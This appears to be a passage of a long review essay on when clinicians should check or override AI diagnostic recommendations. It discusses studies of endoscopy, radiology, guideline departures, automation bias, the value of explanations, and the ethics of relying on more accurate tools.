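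The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of judgements. The endoscopists were right in 710 (69%) without the AI and 770 (74%) with it, while the AI was right in 880 (85%). In 165 cases, the AI was right and the endoscopist who could see its output was wrong. In another 55, the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. Always following the AI would therefore have produced a net gain of 110 correct diagnoses, or about 11% of cases. Roser and colleagues estimate that blind trust in the AI would have led to correct diagnoses in about 16% more cases, but this leaves out the 55 losses.

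The endoscopist had been right without the AI in only 11 of the 165 cases. In the other 154, they were wrong both with and without it. Endoscopists were also poor at telling good advice from bad. When their unaided diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, they changed to the correct diagnosis in 86 of 240 cases (36%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they changed to the wrong diagnosis in 20 of 70 (29%). They were therefore almost as likely to give up a correct diagnosis after bad advice as a wrong one after good advice, and the AI did more good than harm mainly because it was usually right.

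In the study by Roser and colleagues, the four experts ended up with a wrong diagnosis in 46 of the 240 cases where the AI was right, and the other endoscopists in 119 of 640, which is about 19% for both groups. The researchers nonetheless suggest that experienced endoscopists were especially reluctant to trust the AI.

More than half the videos showed cancer or precancerous changes, a far higher share than endoscopists see in practice. Most patients in a clinic have neither, so the balance between helpful and harmful overrides could be quite different there.

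### Is it algorithm aversion?

Roser and colleagues attribute the rejections of correct advice to algorithm aversion, but the term fits only if the endoscopists knew the AI was more accurate than they were. A doctor may also reject correct advice because they don't know how accurate the tool is, overrate their own skill, or see something in the image that seems to contradict the AI.

The endoscopists' own accounts do not show whether they ignored the AI out of aversion to it or out of ordinary confidence in what they had seen. On a five-point scale, they rated its trustworthiness at 3.4 for abnormal tissue and 3.8 for the rest, so they did not distrust it much. In interviews, they often could give no reason for ignoring it except that the advice "did not feel right". To separate aversion from confidence, researchers could tell doctors how accurate the tool is and test whether they accept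 the same advice more readily when it comes from an equally accurate colleague.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied in more detail how doctors use a prediction. They asked 227 professional radiologists to use stored chest X-rays to estimate the probability of various diseases. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's reasons for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

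The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It improved when the AI was very confident and fell when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the predictions also made radiologists who were unsure more accurate and those who were already confident less accurate. Having the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

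According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement and wrongly treated the two as independent evidence, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 50%. The shadow has multiplied the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If the AI also reports 50%, and only because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the report as separate evidence will multiply the odds by nine again and reach 9:1, or 90%. One who gives the AI less weight might multiply them by only three, but will still reach 75%.

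Double counting, in which a doctor treats evidence the AI has already used as if it were new, explains how radiologists could give an accurate tool too little weight and still be worse off for having seen it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in their model, giving the AI too little weight alone still leaves a doctor better off than not seeing its prediction, but double counting can leave the doctor worse off. They do not claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. If the radiologists misunderstood it, telling doctors which evidence the tool has already used might help more than telling them to trust it.

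### Doctors who depart from a guideline

The endoscopists and radiologists judged stored cases for an experiment. Doctors make similar choices with real patients when they depart from a treatment guideline, although the guideline is usually based on a simple score rather than AI. One such score, CHADS2, is for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes about five times as likely. Drugs such as warfarin prevent many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. American guidelines have used it since 2006 to recommend who should take the drugs.

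Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, examined how nearly 5,800 physicians treated 113,000 patients in the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. They treated each physician as learning of the score on the date he or she first mentioned it in a patient's notes. After that date, physicians prescribed somewhat less often to low-risk patients and slightly more often to high-risk ones, but still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

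To judge whether the departures helped, the team used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much the drug would reduce each veteran's risk of stroke. By these estimates, the physicians had chosen whom to treat about as well as random selection would have. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 18% more strokes for every bleed caused.

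The team largely reversed this conclusion in a later presentation, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025). The trials had shown which patients gained most from the drug but not which ones it harmed most. In the veterans' records, patients who stood to gain most also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding. The trial patients were a poor guide to this risk, since only 2.7% of those who did not take the drug had a bleed, while the team estimated the veterans' average risk at 5.0%.

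The team therefore compared the guideline with simulated physicians who made choices like the real ones, under two assumptions about bleeding. None of the simulated physicians did better than the guideline if the harm from the drug is unrelated to its benefit, but more than 90% did if the harm is proportional to a patient's existing risk of bleeding. Under the second assumption, following the guideline strictly could be worse than treating patients at random. The trial data cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.

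CHADS2 was built to predict strokes, and the guidelines based on it do not tell doctors how to take bleeding into account. The physicians appear to have considered it anyway. Many departures from the guidelines that looked like mistakes in the first analysis may have been sensible decisions about frail patients. Similarly, if an AI tool predicts only one of the outcomes a doctor has to balance, researchers who count an override as an error because it raised the risk of that outcome may overlook a harm the doctor avoided.

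### Accepting wrong advice

Clinicians also accept recommendations they should reject. Qazi and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

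About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The group that received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group whose advice contained planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received the planted errors ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the other group. The course therefore did not protect them from the errors, and without an untrained group for comparison, it is unclear whether the course reduced the harm.

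An experiment with errors in half the cases measures how vulnerable doctors are to wrong advice, not the net effect of a tool that is seldom wrong. If the whole 14-point difference came from the three altered cases, receiving wrong advice instead of correct advice cost about 28 points per case. Suppose that correct advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points compared with having no AI. Wrong advice must then lower it by 18 points. If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, the average effect of using the AI is

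(1 − *e*) × 10 − *e* × 18 = 10 − 28*e*

If half the recommendations are wrong, the AI lowers the average score by 4 points. If 5% are wrong, it raises the score by 8.6 points, even though physicians are just as easily misled. The AI does net harm only if more than about 36% of its recommendations are wrong. These results assume that a correct recommendation raises the score by 10 points. That figure is invented, because every physician in the trial could consult the AI and there was no group without it for comparison. The trial therefore also cannot show whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have done without any.

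Planted errors may also affect doctors differently from real ones. A tool that is nearly always right could make doctors less watchful, so that each mistake does more damage. But an AI's real mistakes may occur mostly in difficult cases, where many doctors would have been wrong anyway.

A Spanish simulation gives some support to the second possibility. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in some consultations but not in others. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of the consultations where the suggestion was visible and 39% of those where it was hidden. Researchers who looked only at the visible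 suggestions would therefore have blamed the AI for many errors that doctors were likely to make without it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

Overall, these doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let doctors look anything up. The company that makes the tool also took part in the study.

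### Failing to learn that a tool is wrong

Doctors who cannot spot a wrong recommendation when they receive it might still learn from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments. In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

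The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians made the labels look right by giving the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. At these treatment rates, about 65% of those patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them got the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately among treated and untreated patients. Doctors in a real clinic who followed a tool's advice would have the same difficulty, and they would also have to wait much longer to see the results.

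In the second experiment, 118 physicians used a drug that had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. They gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. Here the physicians misjudged both the drug and the labels.

These experiments do not show that the physicians believed the labels because a machine had produced them, which is what automation bias means. Every physician was told that the labels came from an AI, so there was no comparison group that got the same labels from a colleague. The physicians also knew nothing else about the disease, so it was reasonable to start by trusting the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the physicians' later ratings of the drug should have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

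### Combining two opinions

Some researchers have tried to get more out of disagreements by having the doctor and the AI each form an opinion before comparing them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work this way. It listed where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases. Some saw the AI's opinion first, while the others gave their own answer first.

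Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors' scores with AI. AI helped more here than in the earlier GPT-4 trial with the same cases, where access to the model hardly helped. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working, but the two trials involved different doctors and graders. The 75% comes from the answers that the doctors who went first gave before seeing the AI's, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice.

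Many of the Berlin kidney specialists preferred to form their own opinion before consulting a tool. Doing so did not improve accuracy in the American trial. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

What the doctors wrote may also have influenced the AI, which was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would be counting their own opinion twice, much as the radiologists counted the same X-ray twice.

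UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes how Zöller, Berger and colleagues avoided this problem by using a calculation to combine separate opinions. They took 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had already submitted for more than 2,000 written cases, and asked five language models to diagnose the same cases. Simulated groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models tend to miss different diagnoses. Even one physician combined with one model did better than either alone.

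The simulation is the clearest sign that doctors' opinions can improve on an AI's. But no doctor in it decided whether to override the AI. Their opinions were useful as one input to a formula, so a hospital could not get the same benefit just by showing a doctor the AI's answer.

The language models in these experiments are now old. Qazi, Everett, Cusacovich and their colleagues all tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o, even though Cusacovich and colleagues published as recently as September 2026. There appears to be no published trial of how clinicians override one of today's leading models. Newer models make fewer diagnostic mistakes, so doctors have fewer chances to improve a recommendation by overriding it and more chances to make it worse. It is less clear whether doctors have become better at telling which recommendations to override.

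### When checking added accuracy and when it reduced it

To see whether people's overrides improved on the AI, compare the last two columns.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Barrett's oesophagus videos (Roser and colleagues) | 69% | 85% | 74% |
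| Eardrum images (Yi and colleagues) | 64% | 95% | 90% |
| Written cases, GPT-4 with structured comparison (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85% |

People improved on the AI only at identifying birds, the one task where they were already better than the AI. When the AI was clearly better and people judged the same images or text as the AI, their overrides reduced accuracy. The loss was small for the eardrum images, where doctors usually accepted the AI's answer, and larger for the Barrett's videos, where they often kept their own. With the structured comparison, the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

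Clinicians have a better chance of improving on a more accurate tool when they have information it lacks. The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but they had trouble combining what they knew with the AI's prediction. The physicians who prescribed warfarin may have been right to consider bleeding, which the guideline left out. Most experiments give clinicians little or no information beyond what the AI has, so these experiments probably underestimate how much a doctor who has examined the patient could add.

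Seeing the AI's prediction helped the radiologists when it was close to 0% or 100%, but made their assessments worse when it was in between, meaning the AI was uncertain. A doctor who is already confident in a diagnosis may therefore do better to ignore an uncertain prediction.

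## Whether explanations help clinicians find the wrong recommendations

Clinicians can improve on a tool that is more accurate than they are only if they can find its wrong recommendations. The usual proposal is to show them an explanation, which is information about how the tool reached a recommendation. The German students who argued for checking wanted doctors to have explanations, and some ethicists think doctors owe their patients an explanation too. Experiments since 2022 have tested whether explanations help.

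### What explanations can reveal

Tools that read images often include a heat map that colours the parts of the image that most affected the result. The map can reveal that the tool used something irrelevant. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that identified high-risk patients from X-rays at Mount Sinai but did badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive care patients. But a heat map doesn't show how the model interpreted the highlighted area. If the map highlights the correct part of a lung, the radiologist still can't tell whether the model misclassified an old scar as an infection.

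Tools that work from health records usually list the factors that contributed most to a result. A doctor may notice that a listed factor is a typing error, or that the patient's most worrying symptom is missing. These lists normally come from a second program that approximates the tool, and two such programs can list different factors for the same result. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed clinicians a correct warning that a patient would deteriorate, with two lists of three factors. The vital sign that had set off the alarm was first on one list and missing from the other.

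A language model can explain its recommendation in writing. A clinician can check the explanation against the patient's record and may find an invented test result or a step that does not follow. But a model can also write a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis, and the argument may not describe how the model reached it.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors have long used treatments such as aspirin and lithium without knowing how they work, because experience and trials showed that they worked. London warns that when people value explanations above careful testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed" (quoted in Theunissen and Browning, 2022, *Putting explainable AI in context*). Insisting on explanations could also lead developers to choose a simpler model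 that makes more mistakes. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, reply that this trade-off is not inevitable, since some medical models have been both accurate and easy to explain.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can be justified in believing the results of a process that has proved reliable, even without being able to retrace them. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) sets out Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanations that come from a second algorithm. The doctor cannot see inside that algorithm either, so the explanation only moves the problem from the first algorithm to the second. Durán and Jongsma would instead judge a tool's reliability by whether its developers tested it on new data, compared it with its competitors and consulted experts throughout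 the design.

Amann and colleagues argue that doctors need explanations as well as validation to avoid harming individual patients. Even a validated tool makes random errors, for example from noisy measurements, and systematic errors, for example from training on patients unlike those it is now used on. They expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors. In their view, developers weaken a doctor's ability to protect a patient from a wrong result if they could provide an explanation but do not. Amann and colleagues would accept accuracy alone only where no explanation is possible.

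The best argument for explanations concerns cases where the doctor and the tool disagree. A doctor who knows that the tool is 92% accurate can judge which of them is usually right, but not whether the tool has overlooked something about this patient. An explanation might reveal that. London's supporters can answer that doctors already act on laboratory results without such an explanation. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that doctors know how a laboratory test works in general but cannot explain why one sample gave a particular result.

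Critics also object to London's comparison with drugs. Aspirin works the same way from one hospital to the next, whereas a model's accuracy can fall when the patients or equipment change. Theunissen and Browning cite a Google program for detecting diabetic eye damage. It was about 90% accurate on good images but much less effective in clinics, where many photographs were blurred or badly lit.

This is a good objection to trusting an accuracy figure measured elsewhere, but a weaker argument for explaining each recommendation. A nurse can see that a photograph is blurred without knowing how the program works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, make a similar point about patients who differ from those in the training data. A doctor can compare the patient with a description of that data, as they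 would with the participants in a drug trial. Their review of 34 publications found no consensus on whether explanations are necessary.

Theunissen and Browning argue that clinicians mainly need an "institutional explanation", an account of how people designed, validated and now monitor the tool. A doctor who knows that a skin cancer program learned mostly from pictures of light skin will be more careful when using it on a patient with dark skin. The explanation should also include the designers' aims and who is responsible for finding faults later.

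Clinicians also need to know exactly what a tool predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, across models for the condition. Many models supposedly used the same international definition but left out its criterion for urine output. A doctor could follow every step of such a model's calculation and still misunderstand the result.

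Pierce and colleagues conclude that accuracy is enough to justify treating current patients, while research into causes should improve care for future ones. Explanations may also have uses largely unrelated to finding errors. Rueda and colleagues argue that when software helps decide who gets a donated liver, fairness requires that people can find out how it ranked the patients.

### How informative an explanation must be

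An explanation helps a clinician find errors only if it tends to be less convincing when the recommendation is wrong. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients. Suppose the clinician finds the explanation unconvincing for 70% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing explanation | 828 | 24 | 852 |
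| Unconvincing explanation | 92 | 56 | 148 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

An unconvincing explanation then raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 8% to 38% (56 out of 148). This is a good reason to examine the patient again, but not to override the recommendation straight away, because the AI is still right in the other 92 cases. A convincing explanation lowers the chance of an error to about 3%.

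If the clinician instead finds 10% of explanations unconvincing whether the AI is right or wrong, the chance of an error stays at 8% in both rows, because the explanations contain no information about which recommendations are wrong. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is roughly true of language models, which write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. People are used to treating a good explanation as a sign that the speaker knows the answer, so they become more confident in both the right answers and the wrong ones.

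### Biased models and heat maps

An American experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023 gave explanations a good chance of helping, because it tested them on systematic errors. The researchers showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's respiratory failure. Each clinician was meant to see some cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also got image explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

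Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations seem to have recovered about 2 of the 11 points, but the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave accuracy about 4 points lower than without AI.

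The clinicians may not have known how to read the highlighted areas, in which case training could help. But expertise in reading images does not guarantee that clinicians will benefit from the highlighting. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The second increase could easily be due to chance.

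### Written reasons for right and wrong advice

Khanna and colleagues separated the effect of an AI model's reasons from the effect of its advice. They gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each and asked them to choose among five drugs. The students first gave their own probabilities, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and could revise those probabilities. Half the students also saw the model's reasons. The recommendations were right about 73% of the time.

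When the AI was right, the reasons raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. If a share *p* of the recommendations is right, the average effect is

6.3*p* − 4.9(1 − *p*) = 11.2*p* − 4.9

With *p* at 0.73, this is a gain of about 3.3 points. If the two effects stay the same size, the reasons help on average whenever the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. They helped here because they made students follow the AI's advice more closely, and that advice was mostly correct. This benefits the relying approach, but the reasons hindered checking because students who were given them were worse at resisting wrong advice.

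When the AI was wrong, its explanations did the most harm to students who had done well on a test beforehand and were suitably unsure of their answers, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. Showing the AI's percentages did not prevent the harm, since the loss across all students was 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training to answer 25 exam questions with no AI explanation, a correct one or a misleading one. The students got 21% right without an explanation, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones, according to Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*. Both kinds of explanation raised their average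 confidence on a three-point scale, from 1.42 without an explanation to 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones.

In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the one the explanation argued for, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. So the students were following the argument, not just getting confused. But the questions were far too hard for the students, who knew too little to spot a false step. Such questions often have about five options, in which case 21% is close to the score expected from guessing. Correct explanations also helped oddly little, given how strongly the misleading ones affected the students, so the result may depend on how the researchers wrote the explanations.

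The trial had no group that saw the AI's answer without the reasons, so it shows how much harm a persuasive wrong argument can do to beginners, but not how much of that harm the wrong answer alone would have caused.

Experienced doctors seem less easily misled by explanations of wrong advice. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu and colleagues asked nearly 800 people, including primary care physicians, to diagnose skin diseases with an AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing argument. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

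The explanations may not have helped the physicians find mistakes. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a written explanation. Their resistance to errors probably came from what they already knew about skin disease.

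### An experiment in which explanations helped

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a clear improvement. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

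Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The paper's figures give little support to that conclusion. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning still gave its diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. Those who saw the bare diagnosis did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the short text with it was correct. Radiologists did much worse with the list of five, following a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. The format therefore matters, but radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did not catch more errors than those who saw no reasoning.

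Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. Radiologists may also have accepted more of the correct diagnoses because they saw the reasoning. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for differences in the AI's correctness, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI's correctness was the same in every format. The AI alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

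*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reported a benefit from explanations in the sore throat experiment described earlier. However, all the advice in that experiment was correct, so it could not test whether explanations help clinicians spot mistakes.

Researchers often cannot tell which treatment recommendations are wrong. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians using an AI that recommended fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it. Many followed one part of a recommendation and changed or delayed another. Nobody knew the best treatment for each patient, so the study cannot show whether those changes were improvements.

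### Knowing when a tool fails

A clinician who sees an explanation of one recommendation still has to work out whether something is wrong. Testing a tool on many patients can show when it fails, so that clinicians can be told directly where to be careful. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, each clinician had to notice the highlighted bones and realise what they meant. A warning that the model was unreliable for patients over 80 would have been much easier to use, although the experiment did not test one.

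Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example belong to a group for which the AI is known to do badly, and 30 of its 80 errors occur among them. If clinicians deciding alone would make only 15 errors in this group, they should use their own judgement for these patients and follow the AI for everyone else. This reduces the total from 80 errors to 65, and no one has to judge whether a particular explanation is convincing.

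The evidence for this kind of information is better, though most of it is about tools rather than clinicians. Tests at individual hospitals have found serious faults in AI tools, such as the first Epic sepsis model. There is much less research on whether clinicians make better decisions once they know about such faults. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 175 university students played the part of clinicians and classified tissue samples for an invented disease. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. The error warning made students less likely to pick up the AI's bias. The students had no medical knowledge to rely on, so doctors might respond differently.

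A general warning also cannot identify the wrong 20%, and asking doctors to find them unaided may not work well. In a small Japanese experiment, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), ten physicians had to judge whether the AI's list of diagnoses contained the right one, and they were correct 61.5% of the time. Their own diagnoses were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for ten physicians who did not have to make this judgement, a difference that could be due to chance.

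### Explanations and experience

Clinicians may want explanations most when a tool is new to them. Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They conclude that explanations matter for initial trust, but less once clinicians have seen the tool perform well. Participants also thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff, who would mainly want them when a result was unexpected.

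Most of these clinicians did not mind the conflicting lists of factors as long as the alert was correct. They would examine the patient in either case. One senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. An alert that prompts someone to examine a patient needs less explanation than one that recommends a particular drug, because the examination is a check on the alert.

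Rahman and colleagues interviewed each participant once, and none of the participants had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work. The finding is therefore a prediction about how trust develops. If it is right, clinicians will come to rely on a tool's record, as London recommends, but only on the part they have seen. A nurse who has watched a tool give good warnings for a year may have seen few patients from the groups for which it performs badly, and an update can suddenly change its performance.

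## Whether the duty to the individual patient requires checking

Doctors who check every recommendation may have a moral reason to do so, because their duty is to the patient in front of them rather than to an average. If so, they might have to check even when checking doesn't reduce the number of errors. But a doctor can defend relying on a tool as the best way to serve each patient.

### Each patient's chances

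In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, clinicians working alone are wrong about 120 and the AI is wrong about 80. Before anyone knows which patients those will be, each patient has a 12% chance of an error if the clinician decides alone and an 8% chance if the clinician follows the AI. A patient who cared only about their own outcome would therefore choose the AI. On this argument, no patient has to accept worse chances for the sake of others when clinicians rely on the AI.

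Grove and Meehl describe a patient whose doctor suggests a radical operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die during surgery, and the doctor replies that statistics are irrelevant because the patient is unique. Nobody should be pleased with that answer, since the statistics are the best guide the patient has. Grove and Meehl think it sounds convincing only because it implies that a doctor who looks at the individual will know exactly what will happen, which is almost never true.

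The prisoner in their Russian roulette example should likewise choose the revolver with one bullet, but only because he cannot look into the chambers. If he saw that its next chamber was loaded, he would have to reconsider. Doctors sometimes have comparable information about a patient, as in a broken-leg case.

The argument therefore favours whichever policy gives the patient the best chance, which may not be following every recommendation. In the earlier example, clinicians who overrode 20 well-chosen recommendations made 76 errors, and those who overrode 20 at random made 88. A patient should prefer the first group to a doctor who always follows the AI, but should prefer that doctor to the second group. So whether concern for the individual favours relying on the AI or checking it depends on how good the doctor's overrides are.

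One could object that these chances mean nothing to the 30 patients whom the AI misjudges and the clinician would have judged correctly. A hospital that tells its doctors to follow the AI knows there will be such patients, but not who they are. But if the doctors decide alone, they will misjudge 70 others whom the AI would have judged correctly, and the hospital can't identify those patients in advance either.

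In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick imagines a million children threatened by a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection but otherwise fail, so about a thousand children would die. Frick argues that doctors could justify the second vaccine to every child, because it is the better prospect for each of them. He argues that they could not do so if they knew beforehand which thousand children it would fail, because it would never have been a good prospect for those children.

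### When a better average is worse for the patient

Doctors face something like Frick's second case when they can identify patients for whom a tool works badly. In an earlier version of the example, 50 of the 1,000 patients belonged to a group in which the AI made 30 errors and clinicians would have made 15. A member of that group has a 60% chance of an error if the doctor follows the AI and 30% if the doctor decides. For the other 950, the chances are about 5% and 11%. A doctor who follows the AI for all 1,000 cannot truthfully tell a member of the small group that doing so is in their interest.

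This gives doctors a duty to find out whether a patient belongs to such a group, which is much less work than judging every recommendation. The duty depends on someone having counted the errors, because a hunch that the patient is unusual is not enough.

Counting errors can also mislead when some are worse than others. Suppose the 1,000 patients' errors break down like this:

| | Clinician alone | AI |
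|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | 20 | 40 |
| Needless treatment | 100 | 40 |
| Total errors | 120 | 80 |

If a missed disease is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the clinician's errors do as much harm as 280 needless treatments and the AI's as much as 400. Each patient is less likely to suffer an error with the AI but can expect more harm. If a missed disease is only twice as bad, the figures are 140 for the clinician and 120 for the AI, so the AI is the better choice. The two do equal harm when a missed disease is three times as bad. Two patients who agree on all the facts could therefore have good reason to want different decision-makers. A hospital may be able to remove the problem by setting the tool to report disease at a lower level of risk.

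The argument also assumes that the developers built the tool to achieve something the patient wants. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a serious failure of this kind. American health systems used a program to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The program could therefore have failed Black patients even if it had predicted costs perfectly. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

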